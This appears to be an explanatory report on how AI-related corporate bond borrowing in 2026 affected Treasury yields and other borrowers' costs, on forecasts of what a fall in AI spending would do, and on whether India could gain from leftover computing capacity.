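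The forecasts for 2027 could help distinguish between the explanations. Bank of America expects AI borrowing to grow by about 31% to $685 billion, with almost all of the increase coming from private credit. If that is right, bond investors will have little more AI debt to absorb than in 2026, and any further widening of spreads would be hard to explain by supply. Goldman expects hyperscaler debt to grow by about half, in which case wider spreads alone would not show which explanation is right.

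## Whether AI borrowing raises interest rates for everyone else

AI borrowers paid wider spreads in the autumn of 2026 while other companies' spreads barely moved. AI borrowing could still have made loans more expensive for everyone else, because a company's interest rate is the Treasury yield plus its spread. If AI borrowing pushes up Treasury yields, a drug company with an unchanged spread still pays more, and so do homebuyers and the US government. Economists call this crowding out. AI bond sales have probably raised long-term yields slightly, but inflation, government deficits and the Federal Reserve seem to have had a much larger effect.

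### A record year for bond sales

US investment-grade corporate bond sales for the year reached about $1.76 trillion on 26 October, passing the 2020 record of $1.75 trillion, according to 金融界's *AI投资热潮引爆企业融资需求 美国投资级债券发行规模突破1.75万亿美元* (2026). That figure covers less than ten months, although 정 gives it as a forecast for the whole year. Four companies then sold another $50 billion of dollar bonds by 5 November, so the total must have been at least $1.81 trillion by then.

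Some bankers thought 2026 could be the first year in which companies sold more than $2 trillion of bonds, Euronext reports. That became doubtful in October, when companies had sold only about $79 billion by the 26th. The slowest month until then had been July, at $139.6 billion. Several companies had decided to wait because bond prices had fallen worldwide.

SIFMA, the trade association for American securities firms, had already counted $1.9 trillion of corporate bond sales by the end of August, Brill reports. That total includes junk bonds. Investment-grade sales alone had reached $1.4 trillion by 10 August, according to 金融界's *美国投资级债券发行潮持续升温 单日19家公司涌入市场 年内发行规模已达1.4万亿美元* (2026). SIFMA's total must have passed $2 trillion by early November, even without September's sales.

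The two counts are easy to confuse. Ma (2026), in *Wall Street used to worry that too much U.S. debt would crowd*, quotes the market analyst Ed Yardeni as saying investment-grade sales had reached $1.7 trillion by the end of July. Yardeni was probably using a count close to SIFMA's, because his figure is far above the narrower count for early August.

Consumer prices have risen by more than a quarter since 2020, so after inflation companies still borrowed less in 2026 than in 2020. But in 2020 the Fed cut its policy rate almost to zero and promised to buy corporate bonds, which made borrowing cheap. In 2026 companies set the record while rates were high and rising, mostly because technology companies wanted to borrow so much. Of the nine bond sales of $25 billion or more, only one, by the media company Skydance, came from outside the technology industry.

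Both totals are gross, meaning they include bonds sold to repay older ones. A bank that replaces $10 billion of maturing bonds needs no extra money from investors. The hyperscalers had few old bonds to replace, so most of their borrowing added to the demand for money.

### How AI borrowing could raise other borrowers' rates

The simplest way AI borrowing can raise other interest rates is by leading investors to buy company bonds instead of Treasuries. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert Financial, gave the example of an investor who would normally buy a Treasury bond but "might decide to buy Microsoft", according to The Straits Times' *AI borrowing binge rattles US markets* (2026). The government then has to offer a higher yield to find another buyer. The effect is strongest when the company is nearly as safe as the government and pays only a little more.

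Yardeni made a similar argument in August. He thought that spreads on AI bonds had barely widened despite the huge supply because so many investors wanted them, and that Treasury yields had risen instead.

#### More long-dated debt to hold

Investors usually want extra yield, called the term premium, for holding long bonds, because their prices swing more. If companies sell a lot of 30-year bonds, investors must hold more of this risk and may ask for a larger premium on every long bond, including the government's.

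In the first three quarters of 2026, the usual five hyperscalers sold about $160 billion of dollar debt with an average maturity of 16.5 years. That was about a fifth of the $800 billion the Treasury raised from 10-, 20- and 30-year securities, according to Newsroom America's *AI Bond Boom Lifts US Treasury Yields, AMRO Analysis Finds* (2026). JPMorgan found a much higher ratio, with AI companies' debt equal to 68% of new long-term Treasury borrowing, according to Tiarsmith's *AI Companies' Debt Now Equals 68% of New Long-Term U.S. Treasury Borrowing* (2026). JPMorgan must have counted more AI debt, less Treasury debt, or both.

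Hedging adds to the pressure. TwentyFour Asset Management points out that some buyers of a long corporate bond sell the matching Treasury bond, because they want the company's spread without the risk that interest rates rise. One AI bond sale can therefore draw a buyer away from Treasuries and also add a seller.

AI borrowing could raise the term premium even if it only replaced other companies' borrowing. The Dallas Fed explains that banks, the largest sellers of investment-grade bonds, tend to prefer floating-rate debt. A bank often sells a fixed-rate bond and then signs a swap, a contract under which it receives a fixed rate from a dealer and pays a floating one. The dealer would lose money if rates fell, so it typically protects itself by buying Treasuries or similar assets. The bank's bond sale thus creates some demand for Treasuries, while a technology company that keeps paying the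 fixed rate creates none. If $100 billion of the technology company's bonds replaced $100 billion of a bank's, investors would hold the same amount of corporate debt but more long-term interest-rate risk.

#### More investment and a stricter central bank

An investment boom also raises interest rates by increasing the demand for savings. *Big Tech Debt and UST Yields* (ACEMAXX-ANALYTICS, 2026) objects that there is no fixed pool of savings, since banks create new deposits whenever they lend. Banks do create deposits this way, but the supply of workers, turbines and transformers is limited. If banks lend freely when the economy has little spare capacity, the extra spending pushes up prices and gives the central bank a reason to raise rates.

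Fed chair Kevin Warsh cited strong capital investment as one reason for the September rate rise. When asked why long-term yields had gone up, he said that hyperscalers were raising money and that "the competition for capital is real" (Roytburg, 2026, *Warsh says AI hyperscalers are part of why borrowing costs are up*). But he expects AI to lower inflation eventually by letting the economy produce more, which would allow lower rates.

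#### Who gives way when rates rise

Higher rates normally persuade some borrowers to wait. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called much of the corporate borrowing "almost yield-agnostic", because AI companies expect such high returns that they hardly care what interest rate they pay. John Queen, a fund manager at Capital Group, wondered whether a company expecting a return of 30% to 50% would care about another 50 or 100 basis points, according to Chief Investment Officer's *How AI Debt Issuance Is Reshaping the Corporate Bond Market*. If AI companies keep borrowing at almost any rate, rates have to rise until somebody else borrows less.

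There are signs that AI borrowing is raising interest rates for other companies. 金融界 reports that companies outside technology reacted more to high rates, and that some were selling fewer long-dated bonds and using more shares to pay for acquisitions. PIMCO's *AI financing needs do not override cyclical drivers of yield* found in May that, excluding the hyperscalers, 30-year bonds made up an unusually small share of investment-grade sales. PIMCO considers this a reason not to worry, because the market had less long-dated debt to absorb than the hyperscalers' sales suggested. But the share would also be small if AI borrowing were crowding out other companies. Those companies may instead have avoided long bonds because oil and inflation had pushed yields up, so the pattern alone does not show that AI borrowing was the cause.

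### What AMRO measured

The most direct estimate comes from AMRO, a research office that monitors the economies of Southeast Asia, China, Japan and South Korea. Leilei Lu and Fan Xia compared Treasury yields on days when the usual five hyperscalers announced bond sales with yields on other days. Their sample covered 14 sales between January 2023 and October 2026. It excluded two Microsoft bond exchanges and two sales announced on the same day as major economic data.

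The ten-year yield rose by about 3.8 basis points more on announcement days. Lu and Xia also split the move into parts to see what was behind it:

| Part of the ten-year yield | Extra rise on announcement days | What a rise would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Real yield (after expected inflation) | 3.1 basis points | More demand for savings, or a higher term premium |
| Inflation compensation | Not statistically significant | Fear of inflation |
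| Term premium | 2.5 basis points | More long-dated debt to hold |
| Expected short-term rates | Not statistically significant | Tighter Fed policy |

The whole yield equals the real yield plus inflation compensation. It also equals the term premium plus expected short-term rates. The 3.1 and 2.5 therefore overlap, and adding them would count the overlap twice.

The results fit the idea that investors want more yield because they have more long-dated debt to hold. They give little support to the idea that AI borrowing makes investors expect tighter policy from the Fed. But bond sales are a poor test of the second idea, since investors usually know about a company's spending plans long before it sells the bonds. Looking at days when hyperscalers raised their capex forecasts would be a better test.

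Fourteen sales is a small sample, as the economists acknowledge. The ten-year yield often moves by 5 or 6 basis points on an ordinary day, so two or three unusual days could account for much of the average. Companies also prefer to borrow on days when investors feel confident. Investors may be selling Treasuries on those days anyway to buy riskier assets, which would make the estimate too high. The estimate could also be too low, because investors often expect a large sale and adjust prices before the announcement.

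How long the effect lasts matters more than its size on the day. If all 14 rises had been permanent, they would add up to about 53 basis points, about a third of the increase in the ten-year yield from about 3.8% at the start of 2023 to more than 5.3% in early October 2026. But Newsroom America reports that recent research from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, suggests the effect is short-lived. Temporary hedging around each sale would produce that pattern. If so, AI bonds would explain far less of the increase.

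The Congressional Budget Office has estimated that long-term interest rates rise by about 2 basis points when federal debt grows by 1% of GDP. The $599 billion of AI-related debt that companies worldwide had raised by late November is a little under 2% of American GDP. If AI debt affected rates as federal debt does, a year's AI borrowing would add about 4 basis points, while a federal deficit of $2 trillion would add about 12. These figures are useful only as rough magnitudes, because the estimate is for government debt over the long run and some of the AI borrowing took place outside the US.

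Other evidence for crowding out is suggestive but imprecise. BNY's *Hyperscaler issuance tests long-end UST demand* finds that investors' holdings of long-dated Treasuries have weakened while hyperscalers have sold record amounts of bonds, and concludes that the borrowing "may be modestly affecting" demand. Yardeni noted that private foreign investors had bought more American corporate bonds than Treasuries over the past year, but some of them may have been avoiding the US government's growing debt and would have done so even without AI.

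### Why others could still borrow easily

Li Chang of S&P had seen no sign by early November that the hyperscalers were squeezing out other borrowers. 徐 reports three reasons. S&P expected bond sales by non-financial companies worldwide to grow by 14% in 2026, and by about 7% even without the technology industry. Investors bid for far more ten-year and 30-year Treasuries than the government offered at its September auctions. Spreads also stayed low for most companies.

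These facts are good evidence that money had not run short, but weaker evidence about interest rates. Investors may bid eagerly at an auction because the yield has already gone up, and Yardeni argued that Treasury yields rise even while spreads stay low. The Swiss bank Julius Baer found that Treasury auctions were still going smoothly but that buyers had become more sensitive to price, according to Pound Sterling Live.

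The 7% growth rules out a severe squeeze, but other companies might have borrowed even more at lower yields. Brill says the AI boom supports banks, utilities and industrial companies, which may help keep their spreads low. Because of AI, a utility that builds power lines for data centres could be paying a lower spread over a higher Treasury yield.

Higher yields also attract more lenders. American funds that hold short- and medium-term investment-grade bonds took in about $235 billion in the first nine months of 2026, even though bond prices had been falling. If savers move money into bonds from bank deposits or shares, companies can borrow more without drawing as much money away from Treasury bonds.

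Competition with Treasuries may also have weakened as AI spreads widened. MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* argues that wider spreads reduce the direct pressure on Treasury yields and may limit how much the companies borrow. An investor who wants something as safe as a Treasury is less likely to choose a bond that trades like ordinary corporate debt. This is a sensible objection to Yardeni's argument, which he made in August when spreads were narrower. The objection does not apply to the term premium, because a 30-year bond from Oracle carries about as much interest-rate risk as one from Alphabet.

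### Inflation, oil, deficits and the Federal Reserve

Several things besides AI borrowing could have raised long-term yields. The war with Iran disrupted oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz and raised energy prices, which pushed up inflation. The US economy was also growing strongly. In September the Fed voted unanimously to raise its policy rate by a quarter of a percentage point, to a range of 3.75% to 4%. Fitch noted that the new chair was stricter on inflation.

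The ten-year yield had just reached 5% when the Fed acted. It rose above 5.3% in early October, its highest since 2002, then fell by more than 0.2 percentage points by late that month. Roytburg reports that PIMCO thought most of the rise came from the war and from investors' changing view of how willing Warsh was to raise rates. According to BNN Bloomberg (2026), analysts partly blamed AI borrowing, along with inflation and expectations about the Fed, for a sell-off in May that took 30-year yields to their highest since 2007.

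Warsh named economic growth and the war as well as AI borrowing, but he left out the federal deficit, which bond investors mention most often. The deficit was heading for $2 trillion in the 2026 financial year, and interest on the government's $40 trillion of debt was costing about $1 trillion a year. Warsh thinks the Fed should leave budget policy to Congress, so he may consider the deficit important even though he didn't mention it.

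In *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?*, the economist Robin Brooks (2026) puts nearly all the blame for higher interest rates on the budget deficit. He says policymakers in Washington like the AI explanation because it distracts from the budget. He compares how much each part of the economy saves with how much it invests. In the early 2000s, at the end of the dotcom boom, American companies outside finance invested more than they saved and had to borrow the difference. In the first quarter of 2026 they were still saving more than they invested, while the government was borrowing heavily.

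His data stop in March, before free cash flow at Alphabet and Meta turned negative. He also relies too much on whether companies are net savers at all. Suppose companies used to save $500 billion a year more than they invested, and an AI boom cut that to $200 billion. They would still be net savers, but the government and everyone else would have $300 billion less to borrow from them, and rates would probably rise.

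Brooks's point that long-term yields have been rising for several years in many rich countries is harder to answer, because the hyperscalers borrowed very little until late 2025 and their bonds cannot explain the earlier part of that rise. ACEMAXX-ANALYTICS also cites the Financial Times' finding that the Treasury market is still growing faster than the corporate bond market.

#### Fitch's forecasts for 2027

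Zengin Okay reports that in October Fitch expected the Fed to raise its policy rate once more in 2026, to 4.25%, and keep it there throughout 2027. Fitch expected the ten-year Treasury yield to fall to 4.8% by the end of 2027, about half a percentage point below its October peak. It warned that yields could be higher, for example if the disruption to oil shipments lasted beyond the first quarter.

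JPMorgan expects companies to sell 22% more investment-grade AI bonds in 2027. If long-term yields fall as forecast while AI borrowing grows as JPMorgan expects, that would suggest that oil, inflation and the Fed affect yields more than AI borrowing does. Chris Della Fave of Post Oak Group, which advises companies on raising money, doubts that yields would fall dramatically even if the war and the oil market calmed down, because of AI debt. If oil prices fell over a year and long-term yields did not, that would be good evidence for his view, unless the deficit also grew.

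### What a quarter of a percentage point costs

If AI borrowing raised all long-term yields by 25 basis points, the extra interest on the $1.76 trillion of investment-grade bonds that companies had sold by 26 October would be $4.4 billion a year ($1.76 trillion × 0.25%). The 25 basis points is a round number for illustration, well above AMRO's estimate for a single bond sale.

| Borrower | New long-term debt | Extra interest a year | Who bears it |
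|---|---|---|---|
| AI borrowers, using JPMorgan's count for 2026 | $368bn | $0.9bn | Mostly their shareholders |
| Other investment-grade companies | about $1.39tn | $3.5bn | Their shareholders and customers |
| US Treasury, January to September | $800bn | $2bn | Taxpayers |

Companies outside AI would pay almost four-fifths of the $4.4 billion, although they did not cause the increase. Most could afford it easily. A regulated utility might recover the cost through electricity bills, while a company in a competitive industry would probably have to accept lower profits or invest less.

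The cost grows each year as borrowers replace old bonds with new ones. If the average bond lasted ten years, the bonds issued in 2026 alone would cost companies an extra $44 billion over their lifetime. Homebuyers would pay more too, because mortgage rates tend to follow the ten-year Treasury yield. On a 30-year mortgage of $400,000, a rate of 7.25% instead of 7% adds about $68 to the monthly payment.

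If AI borrowing raises US interest rates, borrowers in other countries would also pay more. AMRO studied the question because Treasury yields influence borrowing costs across Asia. In Europe, American technology companies also compete directly with local borrowers for money because they increasingly sell bonds in euros, as *Big tech, big debt* (Duquerroy, Furtuna and colleagues, 2026) describes.

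Buyers of the new bonds, including pension funds and ordinary savers, receive the extra interest. People who already own long-term bonds lose, because a 25-basis-point rise in interest rates lowers the value of a 30-year bond by about 3.5%.

If the effect were only AMRO's 3.8 basis points and it lasted, companies would pay about $670 million more a year on bonds issued in 2026. If it faded within days, as the BIS research suggests, only companies and governments that borrowed at about the same time would pay more.

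## What a fall in AI spending would do, and who could use what is left

A fall in AI spending would ease some of the pressure on interest rates, but it would also reduce the income of suppliers, workers and investors who rely on that spending. Published estimates of the damage range from 0.1% of American GDP to a credit shock as bad as 2008. They differ mostly because some forecasters assume that spending stops growing, others that it falls, and others that borrowers cannot repay.

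### Who would lose in each case

JPMorgan expects quarterly spending to level off by early 2028. That alone would hurt the shareholders of chip companies and other suppliers, because investors pay for expected growth as well as current profit. A standard formula gives a rough idea of how much:

value of the shares = next year's payout ÷ (required return − growth rate)

Suppose a hypothetical chipmaker will pay its shareholders $10 billion next year, and they want a return of 10%. If they expect the payout to grow by 6% a year, the shares are worth $250 billion. If they lower that expectation to 3%, the share price falls by 43%, to $143 billion, even if no customer has cancelled an order.

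Chip shares may have been going through something like this in late 2026. *Dead Load* (Rastogi, 2026) reports that the main index of American chip shares fell 12.25% on 5 November, its worst day since March 2020, and was then more than a third below its June peak. By mid-November, Schmedders reports, companies supplying the AI boom had lost $4.2 trillion of market value since June, even though the hyperscalers still planned to spend more in 2027.

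If spending fell, suppliers would lose sales too. The BIS's *Progress and peril* (2026), the opening chapter of its annual report, singles out the engineering and construction contractors that build data centres, because their finances are comparatively weak. Nvidia could withstand a bad year much more easily than a contractor with thin margins and idle crews.

Hyperscalers' bondholders might gain from a cut in AI spending, depending on the reason for it. A company that slows down because it has built enough becomes a safer borrower, but one that slows down because customers won't pay for AI may not.

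Lenders would lose much more if borrowers defaulted. Neoclouds, smaller AI developers and some data-centre vehicles are the most likely to default. High-yield funds, insurers and private lenders hold most of their riskier debt. Guarantees would pass part of the loss to stronger companies such as Nvidia.

| Who | Spending stops growing | Spending falls | Borrowers cannot repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers' shareholders | Large losses as growth forecasts drop | Larger losses as sales fall | Larger still, plus payments on guarantees |
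| Bond funds | Probably gain on strong companies' bonds | Mixed, depending on why spending fell | Lose on junk bonds, and may have to sell others |
| Life insurers | Little change | Paper losses that they can mostly wait out | Lose principal on the riskier layers |
| Private lenders | Weak borrowers find it harder to refinance | More late payments and renegotiated loans | Among the largest losses |

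### Why Capital Economics expects a mild slowdown

Vicky Redwood of Capital Economics calculates that AI companies' yearly revenue from outside customers would have to grow tenfold by 2030 to justify the planned investment. She thinks that is possible, but it would mean much faster disruption of existing businesses and jobs than so far. She therefore expects AI investment to grow more slowly in 2027 and fall by around 10% in 2028, which might take 0.1% off US GDP, according to Ma (2026), in *Stocks will tumble much further as AI investment will slow next year*.

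The figure is small partly because the United States imports much of the equipment. GDP counts only what a country produces. When an American company buys a server from Taiwan, investment and imports rise by the same amount and cancel out. Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026) finds that imports have offset much of the investment surge. Cutting $1 trillion of spending by 10% would remove $100 billion, or about 0.3% of US GDP. If two-thirds of that money would have gone to imports, American output would fall by about 0.1%.

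Her colleague Stephen Brown adds that data centres take years to build, so work on current projects would continue even after companies dropped new ones. He also says technology companies have hired few extra people they might lay off. A third economist at the firm, Neil Shearing, estimates that a pullback would reduce growth by about 0.3 percentage points, according to EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026).

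Shearing's number is compatible with Redwood's. Rising AI investment added about 0.3 percentage points to US growth in 2025, and the economy would lose that boost once investment stopped rising. The 0.1% is the further loss if investment fell.

Redwood also expects the S&P 500 to end 2027 about 17% below its October peak. She estimates that the past year's rally raised GDP by around 0.4%, because people spend more when their shares go up, and that a sell-off would lower it by a similar amount. The three effects add up to about 0.8% of GDP over two years or so, which means the headline figure of 0.1% leaves out most of the damage she expects.

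Econbrowser reaches a similar view of the effect of share prices. It uses an estimate by the economists Bigot and Espic that Americans spend about 2.7 cents less for each dollar of share wealth they lose. On that estimate, a $3 trillion fall would cut consumer spending by $81 billion, or about 0.25% of GDP. This would not cause a recession by itself, because consumption had grown by 2.5% over the previous year.

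#### Larger losses in Asia

Taiwan and South Korea make much of the equipment America imports. Redwood expects growth in 2027 to be about 3 percentage points lower in Taiwan and 1 point lower in South Korea, and it expects a further drag on growth in 2028. AMRO, the Asian research office, warned in October that an AI slowdown could weigh heavily on the region, according to Dow Jones' *Asia's Growth Vulnerable to AI-Related Demand, Amro Says* (2026).

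Chetan Ahya, Morgan Stanley's chief Asia economist, was less worried. He said in August that Asia would have no problem if American AI capex came in at $1.2 trillion in 2027 instead of the expected $1.4 trillion, according to 凤凰网's *大摩首席经济学家：AI就算退潮，亚洲也扛得住* (2026). He thought a fall to between $300 billion and $400 billion would be a major challenge, but very unlikely. His assessment was for the whole region, where companies and governments invest about $12 trillion a year, $900 billion of it in energy, so Taiwan could still have a very bad year without changing the total much.

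### Why the BIS compares an AI bust with 2008

The BIS warned in June that disappointing returns could turn the boom into a "protracted investment bust". It also said that a repricing of risk, whether set off by higher interest rates or an AI bust, could hit credit markets as hard as the 2008 financial crisis did, according to 华尔街见闻's *国际清算银行：AI泡沫与“循环融资”崩塌，或成全球金融体系最大风险之一* (2026). *The BIS warns an AI bust could hit credit markets* (Constantin, 2026) also reports the comparison with 2008. The warning includes no probability or figure for lost output, so it does not contradict Redwood's forecast.

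The BIS also points to the canal boom of the 1830s, the British railway mania of the 1840s, the electrification boom of the 1920s and the dotcom boom, which all involved real advances in technology and ended in recession. Redwood replies that a fall in capital spending has not usually been enough to cause a recession on its own. Both can be right, because share prices or credit also collapsed each time. These booms are a poor guide to how severe a recession would be, since they were followed by both the Great Depression and the mild recession of 2001.

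Redwood and the BIS differ mainly in how they expect lenders to behave. Redwood expects companies to adjust gradually to a sustainable level of investment, while the BIS worries that investors will pull back suddenly, even from borrowers that have nothing to do with AI. Direct lending funds, a kind of private credit, manage more than $1 trillion. According to Fortune (2026), they have quadrupled their lending to AI and IT companies in five years, to about 15% of their portfolios. Some funds open to ordinary savers have already had to sell assets because so many investors wanted their money back.

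Fifteen percent of $1 trillion is $150 billion. Even if the funds lost all of it, the loss would be small next to the roughly $4 trillion in losses that the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2009 for the financial crisis. An AI bust could approach the scale of that crisis only if the first losses made lenders stop lending to other borrowers too, as they did in 2008. In July 2007 Ben Bernanke, then chair of the Fed, cited estimates of only $50 billion to $100 billion for losses on subprime mortgages, the risky home loans at the centre of the crisis. But banks had borrowed heavily against those mortgages and could not tell which of their rivals were insolvent.

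Shearing thinks bank leverage plays a smaller part in the AI boom than it did in the housing boom, which is the best reason to doubt the comparison. But the BIS says companies disclose little about circular deals and may have pledged the same asset to more than one lender. According to Schmedders, the European Central Bank warned in November that AI debt was tying parts of the financial system together.

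#### An estimate between the two

In October, Dario Perkins, chief macro strategist at the research firm TS Lombard, described a severe AI bust that stops short of a financial crisis. In his scenario, the boom ends in early 2028, technology shares fall by 40% and investors lose about $20 trillion, according to 华尔街见闻's *AI崩盘终极推演* (2026). Neoclouds and independent AI developers default, costing lenders $125 billion to $190 billion, but the hyperscalers survive. US GDP falls by about 2 percentage points and about 800,000 jobs linked to data-centre construction disappear. He expects a mild recession because households and companies have healthy finances and the Fed has room to cut rates.

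He thinks slower growth in spending would be enough to start it, since one AI company's capital spending is another's revenue. He says about 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue comes from 1% of their customers, most of which are loss-making AI start-ups that depend on venture capital. If investors stopped funding these start-ups, OpenAI and Anthropic would have less revenue and be less able to pay for data centres.

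The 2-point loss looks high for a direct effect. If companies were spending $1.4 trillion a year and two-thirds of it went on imports, stopping all of it would remove only about 1.5% of US GDP. Perkins must be assuming fewer imports or including knock-on effects. Falling share prices could cause some of those effects. If shareholders cut their spending by 2.7 cents for each dollar they lost, a $20 trillion loss would reduce spending by $540 billion, or 1.7% of GDP, although foreign investors would bear part of the loss.

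| Estimate | What happens | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Redwood, Capital Economics | AI investment falls 10% in 2028 | 0.1% off US GDP, plus the effects of slower growth and lower share prices |
| Perkins, TS Lombard | Spending plunges and weak AI companies default | About 2 points off US GDP and up to $190bn of credit losses |
| BIS | Investors suddenly demand much more for taking risk | Credit disruption that could match 2008, with no figure for GDP |

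In late November, the Financial Times and the University of Chicago's Booth School surveyed economists about the next recession. The most common forecast was that it would start in 2029 or later, and the economists considered a collapse in AI spending the most likely cause, according to Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026).

### The case that India could gain

EconoTimes' *India Could Gain From U.S. AI Spending Cooldown, Mittal Says* (2026) reports that Sunil Bharti Mittal, chairman of Bharti Enterprises, said in November that a slowdown in American AI investment could help India attract more computing and data-centre projects, and that he compared the boom with the dotcom cycle. His group owns the telecoms company Airtel, which runs data centres, so he would benefit from such projects.

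If the comparison holds, the argument goes, American companies will build more computing capacity than their customers will pay for, and its owners will cut prices to fill it. Chips, transformers and turbines that American buyers no longer want will become available to others. India, which has a large software industry but few AI data centres, can then get computing capacity for less than it cost to build, while American shareholders and lenders take the loss.

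IANS's *India likely to benefit from slowdown in AI investment cycle* (2026) covers a report which found that doubts about AI spending were starting to redirect global capital, possibly towards India. Such a shift is plausible if AI shares decline slowly and investors look for growth elsewhere, but much less so in a credit crisis, when foreign investors have usually taken money out of emerging markets.

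To use cheap computing, India would need businesses and public services ready to adopt it. *The AI Investment Cycle* (2026), from the Takshashila Institution, a think tank in Bangalore, recommends extending India's public digital systems with a shared layer that makes AI easier to integrate. It also recommends that government AI contracts require several suppliers and data that can move between them. That would protect a ministry whose supplier went bankrupt or merged with a rival.

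### What the telecoms bust left behind

The best precedent for Mittal's argument is the telecoms bust of 2000 to 2002. Telecoms companies borrowed heavily in the late 1990s to lay fibre-optic cable for internet traffic. Traffic grew quickly, but several companies built along the same routes, and better equipment let each strand carry far more data. By common estimates, companies were using less than 5% of the long-distance fibre in the United States in 2002.

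Prices collapsed and dozens of companies went bankrupt. WorldCom, which failed in July 2002 with about $41 billion of debt, was the largest American bankruptcy up to that time. Global Crossing had failed in January with about $12 billion. Asian companies later bought several of the international networks for a small fraction of what they had cost to build:

| Network | Buyer | Price |
|---|---|---|
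| Global Crossing | Singapore Technologies Telemedia, which took 61.5% | $250m |
| FLAG Telecom | Reliance, of India | $207m |
| Tyco's undersea cables | VSNL, part of India's Tata group | $130m |

India benefited from the telecoms overbuild. Two of the three buyers were Indian, and cheap international bandwidth helped Indian companies sell software and call-centre services abroad. The Pioneer's *India’s AI data centre moment* accepts that telecoms brought cheap access to everyone but argues that control over data, pricing and platforms ended up elsewhere. It warns that AI could have the same result, with India supplying land, power and water while foreign companies keep most of the value.

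### Chips age much faster than fibre

Buyers of the failed networks could wait, because an undersea cable is designed to last about 25 years and its owner can raise its capacity by replacing the equipment at each end. Reliance and VSNL completed their purchases two to three years after the worst of the bust.

AI chips last a few years. Large cloud companies have generally spread the cost of servers over five or six years, and some critics think AI chips lose their economic value sooner. If a bankruptcy takes three years to resolve, cable that was new at the start and has a 25-year life would have 88% of that life left for a buyer, while new chips with a five-year life would have 40% left.

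A chip can also become worthless while it still works. If a newer chip does four times as much with the same electricity, a data-centre owner short of power will want to replace the old one, even if the old one was free. Chips make up perhaps two-thirds of a data centre's cost, so most of the money spent in the boom buys hardware that would be ageing quickly by the time anyone sold it cheaply.

Buildings and grid connections last for decades but cannot be moved. Microsoft could get a bargain on a bankrupt company's data center campus in Texas, but that campus would be of no direct use to a hospital in Chennai. Someone could ship the chips to India but would need a site there with power and cooling, and American export rules might prevent the sale.

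An Indian company can use a server in Texas with a delay of a fraction of a second, which matters little for training a model or answering a written question. Indian users could therefore benefit from a glut of servers without owning any, unless rules required them to keep sensitive data in India. But companies in Brazil, Germany and Texas could rent the same servers at the same price, so India would gain more than other countries only if it had more use for them.

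### What India has now

India has about 1.575 gigawatts of installed data-centre capacity, EconoTimes reports. Meta's Hyperion campus will have two gigawatts. The rating agency Crisil expects India's capacity to grow fivefold by March 2030, to nearly eight gigawatts. Running that capacity at full load all year would use about 69 terawatt-hours of electricity, between 3% and 4% of what India generates.

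India as a whole could probably supply that much, but the data centres would cluster in a few places. Open's *Fine Print of a Boom* points out that India has no data centres of the largest size yet, so their needs are still only estimates. It predicts that people who already have hours of power cuts will be angry once they see how much electricity the sites use, and it notes that New York State has imposed a one-year moratorium on hyperscale AI data centres.

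India's government has gathered more than 58,000 AI chips in a national pool, and start-ups and researchers can rent one for around 65 rupees (about 70 US cents) an hour, according to Rising Kashmir. If each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts including cooling, which is a rough assumption, the pool uses about 87 megawatts, or 5% to 6% of the country's data-centre capacity.

The main weakness in the case for India is low demand for the computing it already has. Rhodium Group's *Hyperscaler Heaven* (2026) finds that India, helped by a 20-year tax holiday, is building AI computing faster than it can use it, and that Indian users leave much of the existing capacity unused even at subsidised rates. If 65 rupees an hour does not attract enough customers, 40 rupees may not help much. India more likely lacks trained staff, usable data and products that people will pay for. Takshashila's proposals address some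 of these shortages and would be worth adopting whether or not American spending falls.

Cheap computing after a bust would help Indian start-ups, but India could also lose money. The Core, an Indian business publication, compares Indian data-centre loans with Hyperion's financing, whose lenders charged extra for the risk and have a guarantee from Meta. It found no Indian loan with similar protection in public disclosures. If an Indian bank had lent to a 100-megawatt site in Noida with no tenant, the site would have to compete for customers with half-empty data centres around the world, and low computing prices would hurt the bank.

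The government has a milder version of the same problem. Rising Kashmir argues that the government is subsidising access to an asset whose value it cannot control. If the world price fell below 65 rupees an hour, users would have little reason to choose the national pool.

### Whether anything would become cheap

Strong demand could keep computing expensive even if AI spending falls. Moody's expects demand for AI computing to hold up in 2027 while chips and power stay scarce. In Redwood's forecast, the new capacity companies install in 2028 would be worth only 10% less than the year before, and more people would be using AI. The price of computing might therefore barely change.

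Replacing old chips adds to demand. JPMorgan expects the industry to spend $7 trillion from 2027 to 2031. If two-thirds of that goes on chips that last five years, replacing them at the same cost would take more than $900 billion a year. Better chips would reduce that cost, but companies that stopped buying would see their capacity shrink within a few years. Fibre networks did not lose capacity this quickly, which is one reason the fibre glut lasted so long.

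But prices can fall a long way without a bust. The Hindustan Times column *How the AI Boom Ends* (2026) argues that demand will stay strong but prices will drop by factors of ten. Another Hindustan Times column, *Today's AI infrastructure could be toast tomorrow* (2026), argues that AI will become cheap enough for customers to own and run themselves, so they will have less reason to rent it. Indian users would gain in either case, even if no American company failed.

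It is harder to imagine leftover assets selling at telecoms-bust prices. In 2002 most of the big American and European telecoms companies were in trouble, which left room for buyers from Singapore and India. After an AI bust, Microsoft and Alphabet would probably still have plenty of cash and a use for more computing. They already have staff, customers and power contracts near many of the sites. They could outbid almost anyone for a failed neocloud's best data centres, leaving foreign buyers to choose from the rest.
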